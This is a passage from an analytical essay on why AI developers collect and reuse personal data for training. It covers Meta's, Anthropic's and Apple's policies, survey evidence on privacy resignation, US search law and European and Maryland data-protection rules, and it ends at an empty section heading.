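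The timing of Meta's recordings counts against the view that the data would be collected anyway. In heise's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*, the Yale law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa explains that no federal law limits the surveillance of workers in the United States, and that employers had previously used it only to investigate misconduct or private activities during working hours. Federal law had therefore allowed Meta to record keystrokes for years before its plans for AI agents changed and it recorded them to train a model.

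### Business customers and consumers

A company's ambition is the same for all its customers, so cases where it treats two groups differently can help separate the effect of ambition from other causes. Claude Code provides a close comparison because two programmers can use it to fix the same bug under different rules. Anthropic may train on the session of a programmer who has a personal subscription and has left the training switch on, but not on the session of one whose employer has a commercial contract. Anthropic wants Claude to get better at coding, and the employer's sessions should be at least as useful for that. Yet a policy change in July 2026 again applied only to consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

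Anthropic also trains on chats from people with paid personal plans, so paying for the service doesn't protect the second programmer. The likelier protection is the business the developer would lose. Consumers seldom read new terms, and those who object leave one at a time, whereas a company has lawyers who read the contract, and takes all its staff with it when it leaves. In this invented example, training on the sessions of 1,000 users in either group would be worth 20,000 euros to the developer.

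| | 1,000 consumers | 1,000 business users in ten companies |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment per user | €200 | €500 |
| Users who would leave over training | 10 | 300 (three companies) |
| Revenue lost | €2,000 | €150,000 |
| Value of the data | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Result of training on it | +€18,000 | −€130,000 |

The developer trains on the consumers' sessions but not on the businesses' sessions. If the data were worth nothing, training on the consumers' sessions would also lose money, and the developer would train on neither. So the developer wants the data because it is valuable, but takes only some of it because customers are ready to leave.

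Business customers also differ from consumers in that their sessions contain trade secrets and many of them owe confidentiality to their own clients, so training on their data would be legally risky even if nobody threatened to leave. Whatever the exact reason, developers give up some of the most useful data on their servers to keep these customers. This is good evidence that developers put revenue before capability when the two conflict.

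### Meta in Europe and the United States

Meta recorded its American staff but, as Platformer reported, not its European staff. According to heise, Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, thinks such monitoring may break the GDPR. Italy explicitly forbids employers to log what their staff do, and Germany allows them to record keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

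Engineers in Berlin and California do similar work and have similarly scarce skills, so their individual bargaining power probably explains little of the difference. But workers' collective rights also tend to be stronger in Europe, and their effect is hard to separate from that of privacy law. Meta may also have judged that its American staff would supply enough recordings. If it had needed the Europeans as well, it might have tried harder to find a lawful way to include them.

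Meta also gives European users an option that Americans lack. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, tested this with an American account by making the connection appear to come from different places. When it appeared to come from London, Meta's privacy settings listed a way to object to the use of personal information for Meta AI, but choosing it led to an error message stating that the form was for people in certain regions. The same happened from Belgium. With an American location, the option disappeared. Cole suspected that Meta goes by where someone created the account. Two Instagram users with European accounts reported that Meta had approved their objections.

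Meta probably offers Europeans a form to object to AI training because European law gives people a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interest to use their data. Meta also earns more from each American user, but that seems unlikely to explain why Americans don't get the form. Comparing Europe with the United States isolates the effect of the law fairly well, but only its effect on who can refuse. Meta still trains on Europeans' public posts by default, so if 2% of Europeans objected, it would have the posts of the other 98%.

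### Apple's slower route

Apple earns most of its money from devices, and for several years it built language features without training its main models on what its users wrote. Apple (2025), a technical report, lists the sources as licensed material, public datasets, synthetic data and hundreds of billions of web pages. The company still needed to know what kinds of email people receive in order to summarise them well. Apple described a way to find out without reading any:

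1. A language model writes a large number of synthetic emails, for example an invitation to play tennis.
2. Apple converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as its topic, language and length. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
3. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and picks the closest match.
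4. The device reports its choice, but sometimes sends a random answer instead.
5. Apple counts the answers and generates more emails like the most popular ones.

The random answers apply differential privacy to each device's report. Suppose 10,000 phones choose among ten synthetic emails, and each phone gives its real answer half the time and a random one otherwise. The 5,000 random answers add about 500 votes to each email. If the tennis invitation gets 1,500 votes, about 1,000 of the 5,000 real answers were for it, so it was the closest match on roughly one phone in five. Apple learns this without knowing whether any particular phone's answer was real.

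Apple's own tests found that its 2025 models matched or beat open models of similar size. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an independent study, found that the model on Apple's servers was less accurate than most competitors. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did 16.7 to 22.8 per cent better on MMLU, and the gap was wider on a harder version of the exam. The study linked the weaker results to Apple's privacy-first design, but its test can't separate the effect of leaving out users' data from the effects of a smaller model or a smaller budget. The exams also cover academic subjects, and data from people's conversations with an assistant would hardly improve those scores.

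Apple's next models, announced in June 2026 as a collaboration with Google, were much better. Apple's graders preferred the new server model's answers on 64.7 per cent of prompts and the 2025 model's on 8.7 per cent. Apple stated that it still did not train its models on users' data. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Apple's Amar Subramanya said the company had refined four of the five new models using Gemini's outputs. Google trains Gemini on its own users' chats by default, so Apple may have benefited indirectly from the kind of data it declined to collect.

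Apple (2026) stated in January that it did not use customers' interactions to train its foundation models, the large general models behind its AI features, but it changed this rule in September. Miller (2026) reports in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that since 14 September, people who turn on the new Siri have seen a screen offering "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now". Those who agree to share let Apple use what they say or type to Siri, Dictation and Translate to improve its foundation models.

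Miller stresses that the type of data hasn't changed. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* already allowed it to keep material from people who opted in, including Translate requests for up to two years, and to use it for narrower purposes such as improving speech recognition. But Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* also includes the conversation history of people who use the Siri app, and they will probably tell a conversational assistant more than they told one that set timers. According to reports collected in Tsai's *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (2026), Apple's staff or contractors may also review some of what people share.

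AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) infers that Apple needs customer data to make Siri work well. If so, Apple's change of policy is better evidence that the pursuit of capability drives data collection than any contrast between Apple and Meta. Apple still sold devices, still advertised its respect for privacy, and had no obvious new legal freedom in the United States, but it did have a new conversational assistant to improve. However, its rivals had by then made training on chats ordinary, so Apple also had less criticism to fear. Unlike its rivals, which use people's data by default, Apple asks first, probably because privacy is part of what its customers pay for.

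### A case that fits badly

These comparisons suggest that companies want data because they want more capable systems, while the law and people's bargaining power determine whose data they take and on what terms. If so, we would expect companies to take the least data from business customers and from people in places with strict data laws.

Meta's commercial terms of October 2026 seem to contradict this. They covered businesses, which chatbot companies usually leave alone, and Meta planned to apply them in Europe too. The GDPR offered limited help because it protects individuals, not companies, although information about a company can count as personal data if it identifies someone. Cole reports that many artists and small business owners on Instagram were furious. A self-employed illustrator may count as a business on Instagram but has no more bargaining power with Meta than an ordinary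 user. Large publishers do have that power, and Meta paused the terms after they objected. Bargaining power therefore still explains much of the outcome, though not every business has it.

The role of capability is less clear in this case. If Meta had only wanted to train models, it would have had little reason to keep the clause after removing the word "train", unless it still expected to train under the remaining words. It may instead have wanted the pages to sell more advertising, and revenue alone could have created that demand.

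Researchers could separate these motives by following a company through a legal change that affects only some of its users, as Goldfarb and Tucker did with European advertising. Meta's revised draft, due in early 2027, may also help. If Meta rules out AI development altogether and still asks for the pages, advertising revenue was probably the main motive. If it drops the clause and pays publishers for training data instead, capability was probably more important.

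## Do people's expectations of privacy change, and do they change back?

By the time Apple began asking users to share their Siri conversations for training, training on chats was already common among its rivals. But a practice can be common among companies without being acceptable to the public. The last part of the general claim is that the new practice becomes normal, and testing it requires evidence about what people think is proper and whether they share data because they approve or because they have given up.

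### Approval and resignation

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow use "digital resignation" for the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. Their explanation for why people share their data differs from that of marketers, who often argue that people have decided the discount or free service is worth it.

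Turow, Hennessy and Draper, in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, measured resignation in a 2015 telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users. They classed 58 per cent as resigned, meaning that these respondents agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little. Asked about their usual supermarket, 43 per cent said they would let it record all their purchases in exchange for discounts, but the share fell to 19 per cent if the supermarket would use the purchases to guess a shopper's racial or ethnic background.

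Turow and colleagues concluded that people who give up data are more likely to be resigned than to think the exchange fair. Of those who accepted the supermarket's offer, 57 per cent were resigned and only 32 per cent believed in such trade-offs. But 58 per cent of the whole sample was resigned, and resigned people were no more likely to accept than others (about 42 per cent compared with 44 per cent). Belief in trade-offs was much more closely linked to accepting the offer. About 66 per cent of believers accepted, compared with 37 per cent of everyone else.

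The 2015 survey therefore doesn't show that resignation makes people hand over data. But about two-thirds of those who took the offer did not believe in such trade-offs, so a company can't treat the number of people who accept its terms as a measure of approval.

### Friends' addresses for a pizza

The offer of free pizza for friends' email addresses, which Jones and Tonetti cite, was part of a larger experiment at MIT. In autumn 2014, a student club offered every undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up for a digital wallet. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) used the sign-up process to compare what students said about privacy with what they did. They asked every student for five friends' email addresses, and also asked a random half to name three friends with whom they would like to share a free pizza.

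Students could protect their friends by entering invalid addresses. Among those who saw both requests, about 5 per cent entered only invalid addresses in response to the first, and 2.5 per cent did so in response to the second, which offered a pizza. Students who had said they cared a lot about privacy responded to the offer in the same way as the others.

The offer of pizza halved the number of students who protected their friends' addresses, but that was a change of only about one student in forty. Nearly all the others had given real addresses without being offered anything. They may have seen little harm in it, since MIT's online directory already listed the addresses and they were revealing only who their friends were. The pizza was also not the only difference between the two requests, since the second asked for fewer names and the friends would get some of the pizza.

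The experiment's other results are better evidence that choices can misrepresent preferences. Students rated how much they wanted to hide their transactions from the government, the wallet company and their peers, then chose from four wallets listed in random order. According to Stanford News (2017), the order seemed to drive many of their choices, regardless of the wallets' privacy features. Students who read a reassuring text about encryption that had no bearing on their wallet's privacy became less likely to take steps to avoid surveillance. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports that more information about the trade-offs did not stop students from choosing against their stated preferences.

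Athey and colleagues point out that their results support two opposite policies. Perhaps people need protection from small incentives and misleading designs, or perhaps their taste for privacy is weak and disappears as soon as they have to give anything up for it. Evidence from advertising can help decide between these readings. Very few Americans opted out through AdChoices, which they had to find for themselves, but many iPhone users refused tracking when an app asked them. This suggests that many people do mind tracking, and that default settings hide their objection.

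### Surveys that repeat their questions

Zuckerberg described the social norm about privacy as "just something that has evolved over time". *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* argues that even if teenagers cared less about privacy, this would not prove that the norm had changed, because many people change their habits ten or twenty years later. Only repeating the same survey questions in different years can show a shift.

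*Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) repeated much of the 2015 survey with 2,014 American internet users in August and September 2022.

| | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Want control over what marketers can learn about them | 84% | 91% |
| Have come to accept or believe that they have little control | 65% | 79% |
| Resigned (agree with both) | 58% | 74% |
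| Reject secret data collection in exchange for a discount | 91% | 88% |
| Reject a store monitoring them in exchange for free Wi-Fi | 71% | 68% |
| Reject a store building a picture of them to improve its service | 55% | 61% |
| Would accept the supermarket's offer | 43% | 47% |

Each survey has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the small changes in the first two trade-offs could be due to chance. The increase in resignation is far too large for that. Many more people felt that they could not prevent these exchanges, but people had not become more willing to call them fair. The published shares also imply that by 2022 about 51 per cent of resigned people would take the supermarket's offer, compared with 34 per cent of the rest.

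However, the researchers conducted the first survey by telephone and nearly all of the second online. The 2022 report also gives two versions of the statement about control, one with "come to accept" and one with "come to believe". The second is easier to agree with for people who are still angry about their lack of control.

Opposition may also have become less intense. The share who strongly rejected secret collection for a discount fell from 77 to 64 per cent, and strong opposition to the other two exchanges fell by about 10 points. People may choose milder answers on a screen than on the telephone, but the share who strongly wanted control was almost the same in both surveys (61 and 60 per cent). The fall in strong opposition is the best sign in either survey that people are slowly getting used to the exchanges.

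Surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, don't confirm that people feel increasingly helpless about their data. In 2019, 81 per cent of Americans felt they had little or no control over the data companies collected (Abril, 2019, *Americans to Companies*). Pew's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023) puts the figure at 73 per cent, though Pew regards the results as broadly similar. In both years, about 80 per cent were concerned about how companies used their data.

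The share of people concerned about the government's use of data rose from 64 to 71 per cent over the same period. The increase came mainly from Republicans, among whom the share rose from 63 to 77 per cent, while it did not change significantly among Democrats. A Democratic president replaced a Republican one during that time, so the shift may have had more to do with who was in power than with what the government collected.

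People also feel less informed. In Pew's surveys, the share who said they had little or no understanding of what companies do with their data rose from 59 to 67 per cent. But the share who did not know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without permission fell from 65 per cent in the 2015 telephone survey to 56 per cent in 2022. Learning more about data collection may make people realise how much they don't understand.

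AI researchers and developers are more willing than the public to let companies train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI researchers and developers on this question. Among the public, 90 per cent were against and 4 per cent in favour, compared with 64 per cent against and 31 per cent in favour among the researchers and developers.

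Loakman and Lin recruited their respondents through email lists, social media and a survey exchange, so these percentages may not represent either group. Their question was also more about authors' rights than privacy. Still, a gap this wide suggests that people in the industry can find a practice acceptable long before the public does. Most of the practitioners were opposed, though, even after their field had relied on copied web pages for years.

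### How people come to give up

For *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026), Meng, Liu and colleagues interviewed the same group of Chinese smartphone users in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023. Of the 31 who started, 25 completed all four rounds, and 20 of those went through the same three stages.

At first, participants accepted requests for data because an app seemed to need it. One participant, P15, was glad to give a social app access to contacts so that it could suggest people to meet. By 2020, P15 had looked at fishing content in one app and seen advertisements for fishing rods in another a minute later. As participants noticed such consequences, they turned off permissions, searched less or posted less, but finally concluded that none of this worked. P3 had seen no security problem in 2014 and by 2023 said: "I basically do nothing, because it cannot be solved at all."

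Most of these participants became stricter as they learned what companies did with their data. If collection simply wore down people's standards, they would have objected at first and accepted it later. They behaved much the same in 2023 as in 2014, but they no longer approved of the collection. China's national privacy law took effect in 2021, between the last two rounds, and did not prevent participants from becoming resigned.

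The sample is small, and the researchers found people partly through their own contacts. They also sorted people into stages themselves, although they relied on what each person had said at the time rather than later memories. Five of the 25 participants did not follow the pattern. Three were still protecting themselves in 2023, one never took much interest, and one had given up before the study began.

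Earlier data collection can also make new collection seem unremarkable. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, interviewed 16 American drivers, most of whom owned Teslas. Perry and Ammari call the cars autonomous, but most are ordinary cars with driver-assistance software. To get an early version of Tesla's most advanced software, drivers had to let a camera inside the car monitor them.

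Only three of the 16 drivers had privacy concerns specific to their car. Most of the others reasoned that their phones and companies such as Google already knew everything about them. Ten accepted the collection as necessary for improving the software, the same argument AI developers make for training on chats. One driver recognised that the car collected more data than a phone, and that only the phone let users switch off location sharing, but still wasn't worried.

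These interviews took place once, with people who had chosen to buy such cars, so they can't show that anyone's view had changed. Some of the drivers may have thought the software was worth it. The interviews do show how people justify a new kind of recording by comparing it with one they already live with.

### When the law depends on expectations

In the United States, changes in expectations can affect legal protection. Under a test from the Supreme Court case Katz v. United States (1967), the police conduct a search, and so usually need a warrant, when they intrude on a person's "reasonable expectation of privacy". The person must actually expect privacy, and society must regard the expectation as reasonable. Judges and scholars have long complained that the test is circular. If people expect only the privacy they already have, then taking some of it away lowers the standard a court would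 use to judge the loss.

Suppose a running club posts photographs of its races, with members' names and ages, on a website that hardly anyone else visits. A member could reasonably expect that strangers will not study the pictures. Three years later a researcher copies them into a collection of ten million photographs of runners. Five years after that, universities and companies around the world are using the collection to develop software that recognises people by the way they move. If the police then want to search the collection, a court that asks what people can realistically expect may well decide that there is no privacy left to protect, even though the members have done nothing to give it up. The British test for low-privacy datasets has the same weakness, since wide knowledge and earlier use of a dataset both count towards lighter rules.

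Two American law professors tested whether expectations follow the law in this way. In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in Riley v. California that the police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was surprising and widely reported. The professors surveyed different samples of Americans before and after it. Shortly before the ruling, people thought on average that the police needed a warrant for 66 per cent of the phone searches described to them. The figure was 72 per cent a week after the ruling, 66 per cent a year later and 65 per cent after two years. Only people who had heard of the decision had changed their views.

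The public's expectations barely moved and soon went back. This is good evidence against the idea that judges can quickly change what people expect. It is weaker evidence about the running club, because the ruling increased protection and few people are ever arrested, whereas commercial collection affects people every day for decades. The same surveys also found that expected privacy, on a five-point scale, fell over two years from 4.03 to 3.75 for webcams and from 2.67 to 2.47 for facial recognition, but did not change for phone location records. The falls are small, but they fit a gradual loss of expectations better than a sudden one.

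Donelson (2021), in *The Real Problem with Katz Circularity*, argues that stable public opinion doesn't remove the problem. The concern is that courts will withhold protection from people whose expectations of privacy someone has improperly lowered. Donelson suggests dropping the first part of the Katz test, which asks whether a person actually expected privacy. Courts would still ask what society considers reasonable, however, and widespread copying could influence that answer too.

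American courts have a second test. *The Two Tests of Search Law* (2025) argues that this test depends on whether the government physically intruded. What counts as physical intrusion does not change with the public's expectations, but the test does not help the runners, because a photograph can be copied from a website without touching their property.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a better reply. Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that whether a use of data is proper depends on the people involved and the purpose as well as the type of data. The club shared its photographs with members and their supporters to celebrate a race. Using them to identify suspects involves different people and a different purpose, no matter how many copies exist.

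The norms of a setting can change, so the theory needs a way to tell a better norm from one that a company has imposed by persistence. Nissenbaum presumes that the established norm is right unless the new practice serves the values of the setting better. Using the photographs to study why runners collapse in hot weather might meet this standard. An improper use would not meet it just because it had been repeated for eight years. But someone has to decide what the values of the setting are, which is hardest for new settings such as chatbots, which people use partly as search engines and partly as confidants.

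### When norms tighten

Some scholars and regulators have concluded that special protection for sensitive data is now pointless because AI can infer so much from ordinary data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this "privacy nihilism". They point out that computerised records raised fears of a "dossier society" in the 1970s and 1980s, as state surveillance did in the 2000s, yet data protection law kept its categories.

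Believing that privacy loss is inevitable can help make it so. In an interview published by the University of Sydney, Draper warned that feeling powerless can discourage people from acting individually or together. Some of that feeling rests on mistaken beliefs. In the 2022 Annenberg survey, 44 per cent of Americans believed that some social media platforms secretly listen to people's phone conversations to choose advertisements, a claim the researchers classed as false.

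There is also evidence that norms can become stricter. Many large news sites have barred AI crawlers, Facebook closed Beacon, and Meta paused its October 2026 business terms after publishers objected. Meta's employees protested against keystroke recording, even though American employers had long been free to record keystrokes. In these cases people objected to a new use of data as soon as they learned of it, so years of tracking had not made them indifferent.

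The people who forced companies to retreat could usually see the practice and act together, as publishers and Meta's staff did. Someone who notices an odd advertisement on a phone can only change a setting and hope it works. Most people who have given up on controlling their data still want rules. In Pew's 2023 survey, 72 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of what companies do with customers' data, and 7 per cent wanted less. In the 2022 Annenberg survey, 79 per cent thought it urgent for Congress to regulate companies' use of personal information and 74 per cent were resigned to having little control over their data, so at least half of respondents held both views.

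## Which rules have limited what companies collect and reuse?

Most Americans want more regulation of what companies do with their data. Companies have already had to change some of their practices because of European law, state laws, lawsuits and, in one important case, another company's rule. Some of these limit what a company can collect, while others restrict how it can reuse data it holds or require it to delete that data.

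### Apple's tracking prompt

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a number that apps could once read by default. If Facebook and a shoe shop's app both read it, Facebook could tell that someone who saw an advertisement for shoes on Monday bought them on Tuesday. In April 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask users before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Apps that tracked users had to ask using Apple's standard design to stay in the App Store.

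Meta still wanted better predictions, but the prompt changed the default, so Meta received the data only from people who agreed. *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) cites press reports and analytics firms that put the share who refused at roughly 80 to 85 per cent. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate from AppsFlyer, an advertising analytics company, that at least 41 per cent agreed. Even that would mean up to 59 per cent refused, far more than ever used the AdChoices opt-out.

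Aridor and colleagues compared campaigns that the same advertisers ran on Meta. Some aimed for purchases on the advertiser's own site, which Meta could see only with outside data, and others aimed for clicks, which Meta could see by itself. After Apple's change, the click-through rate of the purchase campaigns fell by 37 per cent relative to that of the click campaigns.

They also compared online shops that relied heavily on Meta for customers with shops that relied on it less. Over 18 months, the more dependent shops lost 22.3 per cent of their orders and 39.4 per cent of their revenue relative to the others. The study's final version, Aridor and colleagues (2025), used several methods and estimated the revenue loss at 8 to 40 per cent. Most of the loss was in sales to new customers, and small firms suffered most. UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns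 for Some Advertisers Plummet* reports that small firms got about 60 per cent of their traffic from Meta advertising, compared with 30 per cent for large ones.

These figures don't measure what the economy lost, because they compare shops with one another. If a runner bought shoes from a large chain instead of a small shop on Instagram, the small shop lost a sale but the runner still got the shoes. But the harm to small shops is real, and it is good evidence that a privacy rule can strengthen large firms. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023) report in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* that advertising companies had also predicted substantial harm to apps. Aridor and colleagues report that other studies have largely found fewer downloads and weaker incentives to develop new apps, and that some apps began charging users.

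Meta began estimating the purchases it could no longer see. Suppose 5,000 iPhone users click on an advertisement and 1,000 of them allow tracking. If 20 of those 1,000 buy something, Meta can estimate that about 80 of the other 4,000 did too. But it doesn't know which 80, so it learns less about who will buy next time. The estimate will be wrong if people who refuse tracking buy at a different rate.

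In February 2022 Meta told investors that Apple's change would cost it about 10 billion dollars that year. Meta's revenue fell by 1 per cent in 2022, to 117 billion dollars, but reached 165 billion in 2024. The company credited much of the recovery to better AI for choosing advertisements. The recovery shows that an advertising company can grow quickly without tracking most iPhone users across other apps. It doesn't prove that the lost data was worthless, because heavy spending by Chinese online retailers and the popularity of Meta's short videos also helped.

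Apple's tracking prompt also left companies free to use data from their own products. Google, which collects data through search, YouTube, Gmail and Maps, gained about 5 percentage points of advertisers' spending as they moved away from Meta. Meta later began using people's chats with its assistant to choose advertisements, which Apple's rule doesn't prevent. *Goodbye Tracking?* compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after Apple introduced the prompt and found about the same number of tracking tools in them. Some apps were using fingerprinting to recognise devices, which Apple's rules prohibit.

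A rule made by a private company can also favour that company. *Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency* raises this concern. France's competition authority fined Apple 150 million euros in March 2025 over how it introduced its tracking prompt. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found the method disproportionate.

### Consent under European law

The GDPR also made many companies ask before tracking people. Aridor, Che and the economist Tobias Salz studied its effect using data from a company that tracked visitors to travel sites. After the law took effect in 2018, the company observed 12.5 per cent fewer consumers, but it could follow the rest for longer, and they were worth more to advertisers.

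This probably happened because some people had already been protecting their privacy by deleting their cookies. Someone who does this every week looks like four different people a month to a tracking company. If that person refuses consent instead, the four false visitors disappear from the company's records and the remaining data becomes more accurate. The law therefore protected people who refused consent, but it also improved the tracking of everyone else.

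The GDPR let each company design its own consent request, within limits, whereas Apple wrote one for everyone. Many companies chose banners that make agreeing easier than refusing. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that these banners neither inform people nor make them feel in control, and that people stop paying attention after seeing so many. Anthropic also made agreeing easier than refusing when it designed its own consent window for training, with the switch already on.

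A browser signal could do for the web what Apple's prompt did for apps, because people would choose once whether to be tracked, in a place websites don't control. An early version, Do Not Track, failed because nobody could enforce it. California law supports its successor, Global Privacy Control, but Chrome and Safari don't offer it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring websites to respect such signals and large browser makers to provide them.

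The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed this proposal from its version in October 2026. Countries including Germany and France had warned that it could hurt European business, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The proposal was the only part of the Commission's package that civil society groups had welcomed. The Council kept some smaller improvements, described in *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). People could refuse with one click, and a site could not ask again for the same purpose for four months. Simple visitor statistics and advertising based only on the page being viewed would no longer need a banner, but tracking people across websites still would.

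### Training on Europeans' posts

Companies in Europe mostly rely on legitimate interest, rather than consent, as their legal basis for using personal data to train AI. A company can use this basis if it has a lawful interest, if it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. A bank that checks payments for fraud meets these conditions easily, since it can't detect fraud without looking at payments and most customers want it to. A social network that trains a chatbot on old posts is a harder case, because the people who wrote the posts did not expect them to be used this way.

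Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train on adults' public posts from Facebook and Instagram. That August it took X to the High Court over its use of posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to suspend the training, according to the commission's *Annual Report 2024*. The agreement covered three months of data, the public posts that Europeans had written between May and August 2024. The commission opened a further inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

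The Commission also asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for a common position. The board published its opinion 14 weeks later, in December 2024. It accepted that legitimate interest can cover AI training if a company passes the three tests. It also said a model is not automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract personal data from it. Regulators could therefore order a company to delete a dataset or, in serious cases, a model.

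Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with training AI on users' public posts. A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop it, and lost in an urgent ruling on 23 May. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that less intrusive means would not achieve its goal as well. It gave weight to the posts being public, to Meta's removal of details such as names and phone numbers, and to users' ability to object. Training began on 27 May.

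The Irish regulator delayed Meta's AI training by nearly a year and obtained a clearer notice and a simpler objection form, but it did not stop the training. European courts and regulators were much stricter when Meta relied on the same legal basis for personalised advertising. An advertising system uses someone's data to make decisions about that person, while a language model mostly learns general patterns. Treating the two differently is reasonable, but it gives companies more freedom to reuse old data for AI than for the business that originally collected it.

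The right to object also weakens once a model is finished. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, from ztfr.eu, points out that there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from the model at that stage.

### A clause for AI in the GDPR

The Commission's Digital Omnibus package would also amend the GDPR to recognize AI training as a legitimate interest. Member states changed their position on this clause during 2026.

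| Date | What happened to the AI clause |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes it |
| February 2026 | European data protection regulators accept it on condition that it includes safeguards |
| April 2026 | Member states reject it in their draft |
| June 2026 | The draft still leaves it out |
| October 2026 | Member states include it in their agreed position |
| February 2027 | Parliament expects to settle its own position |

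The reversal is surprising because the April draft had been stricter than the regulators, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* (2026). In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) still argued for the clause. In July, the chair of the Council's meetings passed to Ireland, where most of the large American and Chinese AI companies have their European headquarters, according to the privacy group noyb. But the timing is only a coincidence, and the clause still needed the support of many other countries.

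Critics and supporters disagree about how much the clause would change. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any use of personal data lawful if AI is involved, including chats and posts from decades ago. On Cornelißen's narrower reading, a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, who could still object. Health data and other sensitive information could appear in training data only incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if it couldn't, keep it out of the model's answers.

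Cornelißen's reading fits the wording better, since the clause refers to the existing legal basis, which includes the weighing of interests. But noyb is probably right that the clause would help companies in a dispute. Today a regulator can question whether training a chatbot is a legitimate interest at all. If the law names AI training as one, the regulator could question only whether the company meets the rest of the test.

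The package's treatment of personal data could matter as much. The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. However, it added a rule on data in which a company has replaced names with codes. Such data would not count as personal when held by a buyer who can't identify the people in it. A hospital could then sell coded records to a developer, who would have far fewer obligations, although the records would become personal again if the developer passed them to someone who could identify the patients.

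Ministers gave competitiveness and lower costs as their reasons. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the whole package as simplifying data, privacy and cybersecurity rules. Even so, a special clause for AI is strong evidence that the pursuit of capability is changing a European rule. The clause also mostly turns what developers have been doing since 2025 into a legal norm.

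The clause is not yet law. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but Germany's reported objections concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, which may be why noyb counts it among the clause's supporters. In October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reported that the groups in Parliament were still far apart. The advocacy site GDPR-OMNIBUS counts more than 1,000 amendments in its *Data Privacy Ranking*. On 19 November, a large coalition including the French human rights league urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

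### Collecting only what a service needs

Most American state privacy laws limit a company to the data it needs for the purposes it has disclosed, so a company can collect more by disclosing more purposes. Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2025 and applies to the use of data starting in April 2026, instead limits collection to what is reasonably necessary to provide or maintain the product a customer requested. Companies may collect sensitive data, such as health information, only when strictly necessary, and may not sell it even with consent.

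As with legitimate interest in Europe, it isn't enough for a company to believe that it needs the data. A weather app needs its user's approximate location, but not their address book. It is less clear how the rule applies to AI training. A chatbot company could argue that training the next model on today's chats is part of maintaining the service, and a customer could reply that the chatbot already works. Until April 2027, the state's attorney general may give companies 60 days to correct a violation, so some early enforcement may happen through letters that are never made public.

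Maryland's law, like other state privacy laws, also excludes publicly available information, which can include a lot of personal data. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images and captions copied from the web for training AI. They found credit card and passport numbers, and at least 136,000 images that appeared to be CVs. The compilers had used software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million faces.

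People had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than 2 million times. Its links came from copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022, before many site owners began barring AI crawlers. Users who want their pictures removed must first find out that the collection includes them. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier collection of the same kind, one of its makers said the website hosting the pictures was responsible. Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should stop treating everything a crawler can reach as public.

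### Deleting data and models

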